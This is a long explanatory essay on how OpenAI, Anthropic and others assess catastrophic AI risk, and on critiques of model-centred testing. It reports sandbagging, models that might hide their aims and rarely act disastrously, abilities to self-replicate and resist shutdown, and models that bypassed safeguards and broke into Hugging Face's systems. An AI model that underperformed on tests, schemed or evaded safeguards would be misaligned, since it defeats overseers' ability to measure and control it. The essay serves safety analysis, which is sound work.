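# Why assessments of catastrophic AI risk centre on the model, and the case for widening them

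## How developers assess catastrophic risk today

In a catastrophic-risk assessment, an AI developer judges whether a new system could contribute to extreme harm, such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack that disables a country's power supply, and decides what to do about it. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, write and publish their own rules for these assessments, called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework covers the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the steps it takes when it finds them.

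These assessments rely mainly on tests of the most a model can do, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Supporters of this approach argue that a catastrophe would come from a few malicious actors or from the model itself, so studying ordinary use and social context adds little to a worst-case test. Critics argue that the danger depends on how much the model helps a particular attacker, how defenders adapt and how institutions respond, so assessments must examine those too.

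OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good worked example because it covers every step and because OpenAI has since taken one model, Astra, through it to the top of the scale. The current text is version 2, of 15 April 2025. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework now that its models were nearing or reaching the critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). No third version seems to have appeared by the end of November. The comparable document from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest.

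### Choosing the harms

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its other policies cover lesser harms. To become a "tracked category", a capability must create a plausible and measurable risk of severe harm that older tools did not already pose, and the harm must be immediate or irreparable. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical capability, cyber security, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research.

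The 2025 revision also removed persuasion and nuclear and radiological capability from the list of tracked risks. OpenAI argued that persuasion does not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It now handles persuasion through usage rules and investigations of influence operations. Nuclear and radiological capability moved to a separate list of "research categories", partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That list also includes a model's ability to carry out long operations without human direction, to copy itself and resist shutdown, to undermine its safeguards, and to underperform on safety tests. OpenAI studies these abilities but sets no High or Critical level for them. As a result, much of what the field calls loss of control, in which an AI system acts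 against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot promptly stop or correct, has no threshold of its own in the 2025 text.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, without setting a numerical threshold. It deliberately avoids any statutory definition. An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition, but whether it would meet Anthropic's is open to interpretation.

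### Threat models and thresholds

A threat model describes how an actor could use an AI capability to cause a specific harm. In one of OpenAI's threat models for biology, an AI model helps people outside any government, who have only basic technical training, make a known pathogen, and biological terrorism becomes more likely and more frequent. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews and approves each threat model. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt.

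OpenAI uses two capability levels. High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while Critical capability opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives someone with basic technical training enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create a known biological or chemical threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the gravest class of agents on the US disease-control agency's list, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat through connected equipment with no human involved |
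| Cyber security | The model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | The model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |

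Under its own rules, OpenAI may not release a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must protect the model with stronger security during development. A model rated Critical must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. If OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must halt further development.

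Anthropic's biological thresholds resemble these. The first covers models that significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The second covers novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it when a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom Anthropic supposes there are perhaps hundreds. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is similar. It requires fully automated AI research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

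The two companies differ more over misaligned systems, which pursue ends their developers did not intend. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Reliance and access depend as much on the organisation using a model as on the model itself, so Anthropic heads the column listing these thresholds "Capability or usage threshold". It also chooses not to specify in advance which tests would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to make a reasoned argument for safety, as it now does in documents such as its *Risk Report* (2026).

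### Testing what the model can do

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, here in a dangerous domain. OpenAI runs these tests on every frontier model it plans to release and on internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. It tests again after a significant change, such as a decision to release a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The routine tests are automated "scalable evaluations". For each one, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that would indicate the model may have crossed a capability threshold. In biology, domain experts wrote tests that follow the making of a weapon through five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. These tests cover tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work, and check whether the model can use tools directly, for example to order precursor materials online.

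A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if the testers did not try hard to draw it out. This effort to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and OpenAI aims to approximate what the adversary in the threat model could extract. Testers therefore use the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. They also use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a refusal could be mistaken for an inability, and an attacker who got around the refusal would have a far more capable system than the test results suggested. If OpenAI intended to release the weights, testers would also have to train the model further on dangerous tasks, since an attacker could do the same.

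Even so, OpenAI regards the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better techniques keep appearing after the test. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy's change log that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, including sampling several answers and keeping the best, and prompting the model to reason step by step, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Tests can also underestimate a model's ability because of "sandbagging", in which the model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real conditions. OpenAI responds to sandbagging by finding a method of elicitation that overcomes it or, failing that, by assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

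OpenAI staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it, or needs a "deep dive". A deep dive can include adversarial testing by human experts, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators. The group weighs all the evidence, and no score settles the decision automatically. This judgement becomes hard near a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research then in force, but added that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

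Astra went through the same stage in a little over three weeks. In early August 2026 OpenAI's internal tests of the unreleased model showed significant advances in coding and cyber security. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability on the basis of the results and expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that this view was preliminary, but OpenAI acted on it at once. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations examine the model. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI formally classed Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. Its *Path to Astra* described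 a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### Safeguards and the decision to release

Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to reduce the danger, such as refusals, monitoring, security and limits on access. OpenAI plans them separately for malicious users and for misaligned models.

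A developer can argue that malicious users could not do catastrophic harm with its model because the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its refusals. It can also argue that monitoring would catch abuse before the harm reached an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. To address the risk of misalignment, it can argue that the model lacks the autonomy to do severe harm, that it reliably acts on human values or instructions, that human and AI overseers would catch harmful behaviour, or that the model has no access to the tools it would need to cause severe harm.

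Each of these claims needs its own evidence. OpenAI used to re-run the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on, but now calls that approach flawed. It suggests measures such as the resources a red team (specialists who play the attacker) needs to break through the safeguards, how often jailbreaks occur in real use, and how quickly staff patch known jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent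 harm by itself. Once staff or customers use the model for real work, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on classifiers, smaller programs that detect and block dangerous requests. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for abuse across many accounts. Two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, reserve stronger capabilities for vetted specialists.

The next step is to judge the remaining risk. Under the 2025 framework, staff write a Safeguards Report describing the ways severe harm could still occur, the evidence on each safeguard, the residual risk and any known gaps. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the report against the capability level, the threat model and the risk that other developers' releases have already created. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards.

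The group advises but has no veto. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The standard throughout is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI attaches no probability to that phrase, so two careful reviewers could read the same report and disagree about whether the safeguards meet the standard.

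In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but as far as the public record shows, it was still rewriting the rules for such models when Astra reached that level. OpenAI did slow its work, though. Axios reported that it had paused two weeks of deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback, and had kept its largest planned run on hold. Many research jobs that involved Astra or cyber security also stayed on pause until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the early evidence on Astra and a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

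OpenAI seems to have published its safeguards for a Critical model in the announcement of 1 September, without a new edition of the framework, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether the August pauses amounted to the halt that the 2025 rule prescribes. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and said a framework to codify this was in progress.

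### Uplift, marginal risk and absolute risk

The judgement about remaining risk depends heavily on the comparison behind it, and three terms keep the possible comparisons apart.

Uplift is how much better a person or group performs a task with the model than with the tools they already had. If 10 in 100 students complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 25 in 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

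Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to that already posed by existing tools, including other AI models. A model that gives users a 15-point uplift over a search engine adds almost no marginal risk if anyone can already download a rival model that gives the same uplift.

Absolute risk is the total risk that remains after safeguards, regardless of what other developers do. Suppose a model, with all its safeguards working, still has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of being used in a mass-casualty attack. Its absolute risk is one in a thousand per year, even if the attacker could have used a rival developer's model instead.

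The result of an assessment depends heavily on the baseline. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a baseline world with no AI models better than those of 2023. A fixed baseline stops the threshold from rising as newer models become ordinary tools. It also lets a model cross the threshold when its marginal risk is small, meaning that it adds little to the risk from what is already available. OpenAI considers marginal risk later, when it decides how strong the safeguards must be, and under certain conditions it may take a rival's less careful release into account. Anthropic used to commit to an acceptable level of absolute risk regardless of its competitors. Its current policy separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

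### The three layers of an assessment

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed sorting evaluations into three layers in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). The paper considers the harms of generative AI in general, including misinformation and biased output, and starts from the premise that context determines whether a capability causes harm. The capability layer covers what a system produces and can do in isolation. The human interaction layer covers who uses the system, what they want from it, and whether it changes what they do. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and society. For false medical advice, an evaluator would first measure how often a model gives it, then whether patients believe and follow it, and then whether trust in doctors or the load on hospitals changes.

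OpenAI's procedure touches all three layers, but it gathers most of its evidence on one of them.

| Step | Layer the step concerns | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the harms | Systemic | Expert judgement |
| Threat models | Human interaction and systemic | Expert judgement and outside research |
| Capability thresholds | Capability, often in terms of what a person could do with it | The threat model |
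| Testing | Capability | Automated tests, with expert or laboratory studies in some cases |
| Safeguards | Human interaction | Red-team attacks and monitoring of real use |
| Remaining risk | All three | The two internal reports and a review of other developers' releases |
| Release | All three | The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |

These assessments centre on the model, but they also consider its users and society. OpenAI's threat models include novices, experts and professional hackers, and its safeguards act on accounts, identities and patterns of use. Its framework also assumes that a new biological agent as dangerous as the worst known ones would meet "few available societal safeguards", and that automated hacking could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The framework commits OpenAI to contribute to pandemic preparedness and better cyber defence, but does not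 require it to measure how fast a health system could contain an outbreak or how fast software users install a patch.

Capability tests carry extra weight because they come first. If a model scores below the thresholds OpenAI set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. Nobody then has to study what real users could do with the model. OpenAI lists laboratory studies in which people attempt a task with the model's help among its deep dives. Such studies would belong to the human interaction layer, but they are optional, and the group can choose whether to call for them.

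OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), keeps the emphasis on the model. It calls for capability thresholds shared by all developers, who would have to prove their safeguards sufficient before passing each one. It names perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as the most promising yardstick, alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

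## The case for testing worst-case capability

The argument for putting capability tests first took its present form in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and various universities and research institutes, and the frameworks those companies later wrote follow much of the same outline. The paper argues that because developers do not choose every ability a model picks up in training, a model could turn out to be good at hacking, deception or weapons design without anyone intending it. For harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, it proposes two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations look for a tendency to cause it.

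Its rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". An evaluator who follows this rule checks whether the model is capable of such harm, without estimating how many people would misuse it or how likely it is to pursue goals of its own.

This differs from regulating AI by its field of use, as the draft EU AI Act did with its list of high-risk applications. A chatbot that helps pupils with chemistry homework works in a low-risk field, but if the same model could help someone make a nerve agent, a regulator could learn little about the danger from the field. Shevlane and colleagues wanted regulators to look at both, and concentrated on the model because few existing tests aimed at harm on this scale. They left out "structural risks", which depend heavily on how AI interacts with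 social, political and economic forces, because model tests reveal less about them, and did not claim that those risks were smaller.

### A few people could cause the harm

Many harms from software add up over millions of users. If a chatbot gives slightly wrong medical advice, a study of ordinary patients has a good chance of detecting the harm. An engineered epidemic, by contrast, needs only one group to succeed. OpenAI has this in mind when it warns, under its Critical threshold for cyber security, of catastrophe from "unilateral actors", people who can cause it without anyone else's cooperation.

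As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has 500 million users, of whom 10 are able and willing to attempt mass harm. Each of the ten has a 0.1% chance of success in any year without the model and a 1% chance with it. If their attempts are independent, the yearly chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, without the model, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, with it. The model makes catastrophe nearly ten times as likely, even if the other 499,999,990 users are harmless.

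Suppose researchers pick 150 users at random and study what they do with the model. The chance that the group includes any of the ten is about three in a million. To have an even chance of including one, the researchers would need more than 30 million participants. A study of 150 people might be excellent evidence about medical advice, but it would almost certainly give the same result for the dangerous model as for a harmless one.

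Statistics from real use have the same problem. OpenAI suggests the frequency of jailbreaks among its users as one measure of whether safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, objects that this figure could give little evidence about a sophisticated team that repeatedly breaks through a new model's safeguards. The figure might be adequate for a harm that becomes serious only when a hundred teams attempt it, but it is the wrong measure for a harm that is serious even if only one team attempts it.

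The argument is good against surveys of ordinary users but weaker against studies of people in general, because researchers do not have to recruit at random. OpenAI and Anthropic both define their first biological threshold around people with basic scientific training. A laboratory can recruit such people and measure how much a model helps them, without needing anyone who wants to do harm.

Testing the model also can't provide some of the numbers in the example. The 1% depends on the attacker's skill, materials and luck, and on whether anyone stops the attack. If better defences halved the 1%, the yearly risk would fall from about 10% to about 5%. The risk also depends on how many of the ten the model helps, and would be about 2% a year if it helped only one. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful" help to novices, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out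 that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

The same commentary also raises the possibility that a scheming model, one that hides its aims from its developers, might take catastrophic actions so rarely that none appears in testing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of finding nothing, but in a service handling a million tasks a day, the model would do something disastrous about once a day. So tests of how a model usually behaves are weak for the same reason that surveys of ordinary users are uninformative. This lends some support to capability testing, because a model that is unable to carry out an attack is safe whatever it is inclined to do.

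### Where and when a developer can act

A developer can delay a training run, change the training methods, restrict access to a model or hold it back, but it cannot vaccinate a population or patch a hospital's computers. Shevlane and colleagues link test results to these decisions, as well as to security and to what a company reports to outsiders. On this view, the model is the one place where a single organisation can reduce the danger from many possible attackers at once, including ones nobody has thought of.

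In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some Astra work on the basis of a preliminary finding, without first having to work out who might attack what. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it also began building in alignment and security safeguards earlier in development and gave more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act. Such measures take substantial computing power; *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

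However, a developer controls only its own models, and competition can weaken even that control. After the 2025 revision, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it judged a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI attaches conditions, including that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's.

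Developers can also run capability tests before anyone outside the company has used the model, whereas evidence about real use comes afterwards. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no record to learn from. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote to its framework, writing that it learns what it can from past releases but that new kinds of severe harm may call for significant safeguards against events that have never occurred.

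Shevlane and colleagues propose that a developer first test smaller models to forecast what a larger one will be able to do. The developer would then test the larger model at regular intervals during training, before release, and after release, because users find applications that nobody foresaw. It would also widen access in stages as evidence of safety accumulates.

Early testing has weaknesses of its own. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two. Both researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. First, forecasting dangerous abilities works only if milder "precursor" abilities appear earlier and leave enough time to react. The two might instead appear together, for instance because one improvement in training produces both. Second, a misaligned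 model could do harm during training or inside the company, before any test the developer schedules for release.

The tests themselves can be dangerous. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues warned that a poorly managed test of whether a model can spread itself might let it do so. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a different but related accident. Free Press Journal placed it among several incidents in which models from leading developers had bypassed safeguards during testing.

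Testing before release matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. If a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats misuse of such models as relatively low-stakes because small-scale misuse will probably occur and come to light before anything larger, and the company can then respond. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy and train it further, and the developer can't withdraw it. Theft has much the same effect, and Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that determined states could already steal the weights of frontier models. The case for assuming a capable and malicious attacker is strongest when weights are published, because the developer's single decision has to be right for every later user.

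### Which harms qualify

These arguments suit some harms much better than others, and the five criteria a risk must meet to become one of OpenAI's tracked categories show which. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents the criteria as a way to choose the capabilities that most need preparation in advance.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path that leads from the capability to a severe harm |
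| Measurable | Tests, existing or new, whose results closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost, using the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists |

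The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, traces the last criterion to Meta's framework. This criterion matters a lot. A worst-case test before release adds less if society can notice a harm and repair it, because waiting for evidence from real use is then tolerable. If society cannot, the test may be the last useful warning. But to apply the criterion, OpenAI must judge how well society could respond, and it does so before any testing begins.

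Persuasion fell outside the criteria in April 2025. The first version of the framework had tracked it, with a Critical level for a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The second version neither tracks it nor lists it as a research category. To support its view that many of the problems were for society to solve, OpenAI pointed to its work with C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for recording where images and other media come from, and its backing for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

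There is a reasonable case for the change. Influence on an election usually builds up over many conversations and many speakers, and its effect depends on the press, the law and the other side's campaign. A score for one model in a laboratory captures little of that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which strongly criticises much of the 2025 text, agrees with the removal, though it still raises some concerns about manipulation and deception. But worst-case testing does not by itself require the removal. Shevlane and colleagues had included both persuasion and political strategy in their list of dangerous capabilities.

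thezvi makes the best argument against the removal. No response by society could cope with a model at the old Critical level, on this view, and the harm might be impossible to undo precisely because the people affected, once persuaded, would not want to undo it. If that is right, extreme persuasion does meet the fifth criterion. Much then depends on whether OpenAI was deciding about the influence operations it could already see or about the far stronger model that its own first framework had described.

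Manipulation has since returned in a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control) but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It still holds that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand.

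The persuasion decision illustrates a wider objection from thezvi, that the framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". Requiring a good test before setting a threshold favours the risks that testers already know how to handle. A larger risk with no good test gets no threshold, and so no automatic halt. thezvi also criticises the downgrading of models' ability to replicate themselves and to act for long periods without direction, because autonomy is already advancing quickly.

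OpenAI responds that it cannot yet measure the risks in its research categories well. It commits to developing threat models and tests for them, and may move the categories to tracked status when they mature. Some of these categories already affect how OpenAI judges safeguards. If a model with High or Critical capability in a tracked category also demonstrates the ability to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's case for those safeguards must still hold given that ability.

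The answer is fair for risks that OpenAI has named but cannot yet test. Even for these, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that it is unclear when, or whether, OpenAI will measure the research categories, and that OpenAI's promise to publish results mentions only the tracked ones. The answer does not work for persuasion, which is on neither list. The framework also no longer has a place for dangers that nobody has named. Its first version had a category called "unknown unknowns". thezvi regrets its loss, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the category never made sense and that OpenAI ignored it.

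### Whether a test can show that a model is safe

The simplest argument for capability testing is that a model cannot supply an ability it lacks. If it cannot help anyone make a pathogen, even the most determined user will get no such help from it, and nobody has to predict how users, police or hospitals would behave. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that until then "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to release in the tracked areas, but warned that this was about to end. For cyber security it had ended by 1 September 2026, when OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, and from then on the company had to base its case for safety on its safeguards.

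While the argument can still be used, it needs an upper bound on what the model can do, but Barnett and Thiergart contend that tests provide only lower bounds. A success proves that the model has an ability, but after a failure there is no principled way to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers did not find how to bring it out.

Their main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write data beyond the memory set aside for it. In the first tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. A later effort, Project Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Shevlane and colleagues mention an earlier case, in which GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly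 improve its performance.

OpenAI accepts that low scores in any single round of testing don't show that a model is safe, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the point. Yet the company's Safety Advisory Group can clear a model whose scores stay below levels set in advance, so in practice OpenAI treats low scores as evidence of safety.

How much this matters depends on who might use the hidden ability. For misuse, evaluators only have to find what an attacker could find. Barnett and Thiergart concede that this is possible in principle when evaluators have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that does not refuse, or the means to train it on dangerous tasks. Evaluators lose these advantages if attackers have the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably find more than amateurs can, but are less sure about states, and in 2024 they considered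 it extremely likely that existing tests were missing something important.

When a model acts on its own, the evaluators are competing with the model itself. It might use abilities that no human managed to draw out, or underperform on purpose in tests. Further training can reveal some hidden abilities, but only where people can supply examples of the skill, which they cannot do for a class of software flaw that no human has identified. Low scores alone therefore give little assurance that a highly capable model will not cause a loss of control.

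For misuse, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* offers a practical reply. It observes that these tests are meant to find an upper bound, and that a developer can get one by adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would achieve. If a model scores 40 and the evaluators think attackers might add 20 points, they should treat its score as 60. The commentary faulted OpenAI's 2025 framework for leaving this out. OpenAI has since moved some way towards it. In the *Frontier Governance Framework* it commits to "appropriate safety margins", though it gives no figure for them, and explains that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

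Choosing the size of the buffer is the difficult part. The scores in the GPT-4 Turbo example rose by 66 points on a single attempt, so a 20-point buffer would have been far too small. The upper bound that a buffer provides is only as reliable as the forecast of future elicitation behind it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the company can often correct a bad forecast by testing again and tightening access, but if the weights are public, the buffer has to cover every improvement that anyone will ever make.

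### OpenAI's test of its own open weights

Before releasing the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that malicious users could train the model further, so a rigorous assessment has to cover the changes they could feasibly make. Developers of other recent open models had estimated the danger by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but that rate is of little use for judging a copy whose refusals someone has removed.

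In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then produced their own worst-case versions for biology and cyber security, which OpenAI has not released, and compared them with other systems.

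| Worst-case gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cyber security |
|---|---|---|
| o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High | Worse on every internal benchmark but one, where it led by a point; about equal on tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit | No better on any test |
| Other open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin; about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests | No comparison |
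| Human experts | Ahead on some written tests, behind on finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human baseline; without hints, every model failed in every simulated network |

The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this training had not brought the model to High in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to publish. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capability that was freely available, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

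This use of worst-case testing is hard to fault in principle, because it gave OpenAI an estimate of what a strong attacker could do with the model before an irreversible release. But the result is still a lower bound, and Wallace and colleagues list reasons why someone else might get further. Their specialist training data were small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolding was simple. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps towards a weapon. The researchers also did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training, which probably made gpt-oss look more capable by comparison and so overstated what its release would add. Some scores were uncertain by several percentage points, too much to distinguish models that performed so similarly.

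The comparison also became outdated quickly. In August 2025, OpenAI judged every model it had evaluated to be well below High in cyber security. Astra reached Critical about a year later. The gpt-oss weights remain in circulation, and their users can apply any techniques discovered since.

Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone. A series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring freely available models to High or Critical capability. They expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They called for methods that would stop users from retraining a model for dangerous tasks, and for broader investment in technologies that make society more resilient to biological and cyber threats.

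## The case for assessing people, defences and institutions

Wallace and colleagues estimated how much a skilled attacker could get out of gpt-oss. They did not study whether a laboratory supplier would turn that attacker away, or how soon a hospital would notice the first patients. Researchers who want wider assessments think the danger of a model depends heavily on the answers to such questions, which developers now reach mostly by expert judgement.

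### What a model does not know about its user

The clearest statement of this view is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. They argue that, with few exceptions, safety questions "cannot be asked and answered at the levels of models alone", because the same output can be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses it and for what.

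Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful file or web page. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. Its text is ordinary office prose, and the criminal has no reason to show the model the harmful attachment. A developer could therefore prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all.

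Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biological weapons. Information on creating pathogens is already online, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask a model concern synthetic biology in general, so a developer could be certain of giving no help only by making the model refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist could use even a model that wrote only true sentences. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

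Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build "a computer that can't be used for bad things". They think defences belong mainly downstream, where attackers use a model's output. Defences against phishing, for example, include email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses, which engineers have been improving for about two decades.

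A developer could try to fix the problem by giving the model access to its user's personal information, so that it could better judge the user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. But such access would break a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have access only to what it needs, and would give attackers a new way to steal personal data.

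Narayanan and Kapoor limit the 2024 argument mainly to misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and attacks that manipulate a model's inputs. They make exceptions for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person consented. They accept that studying models makes sense when the worry is wrong legal or medical advice, and they do not call testing or alignment useless. In the 2025 essay, they add that alignment can hinder casual attackers.

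The argument weakens a developer's case for its safeguards more than it weakens its capability tests. OpenAI measures capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so the scores do not depend on the model inferring users' intentions. Any claim by OpenAI that the released model refuses dangerous requests would cover only requests that look dangerous.

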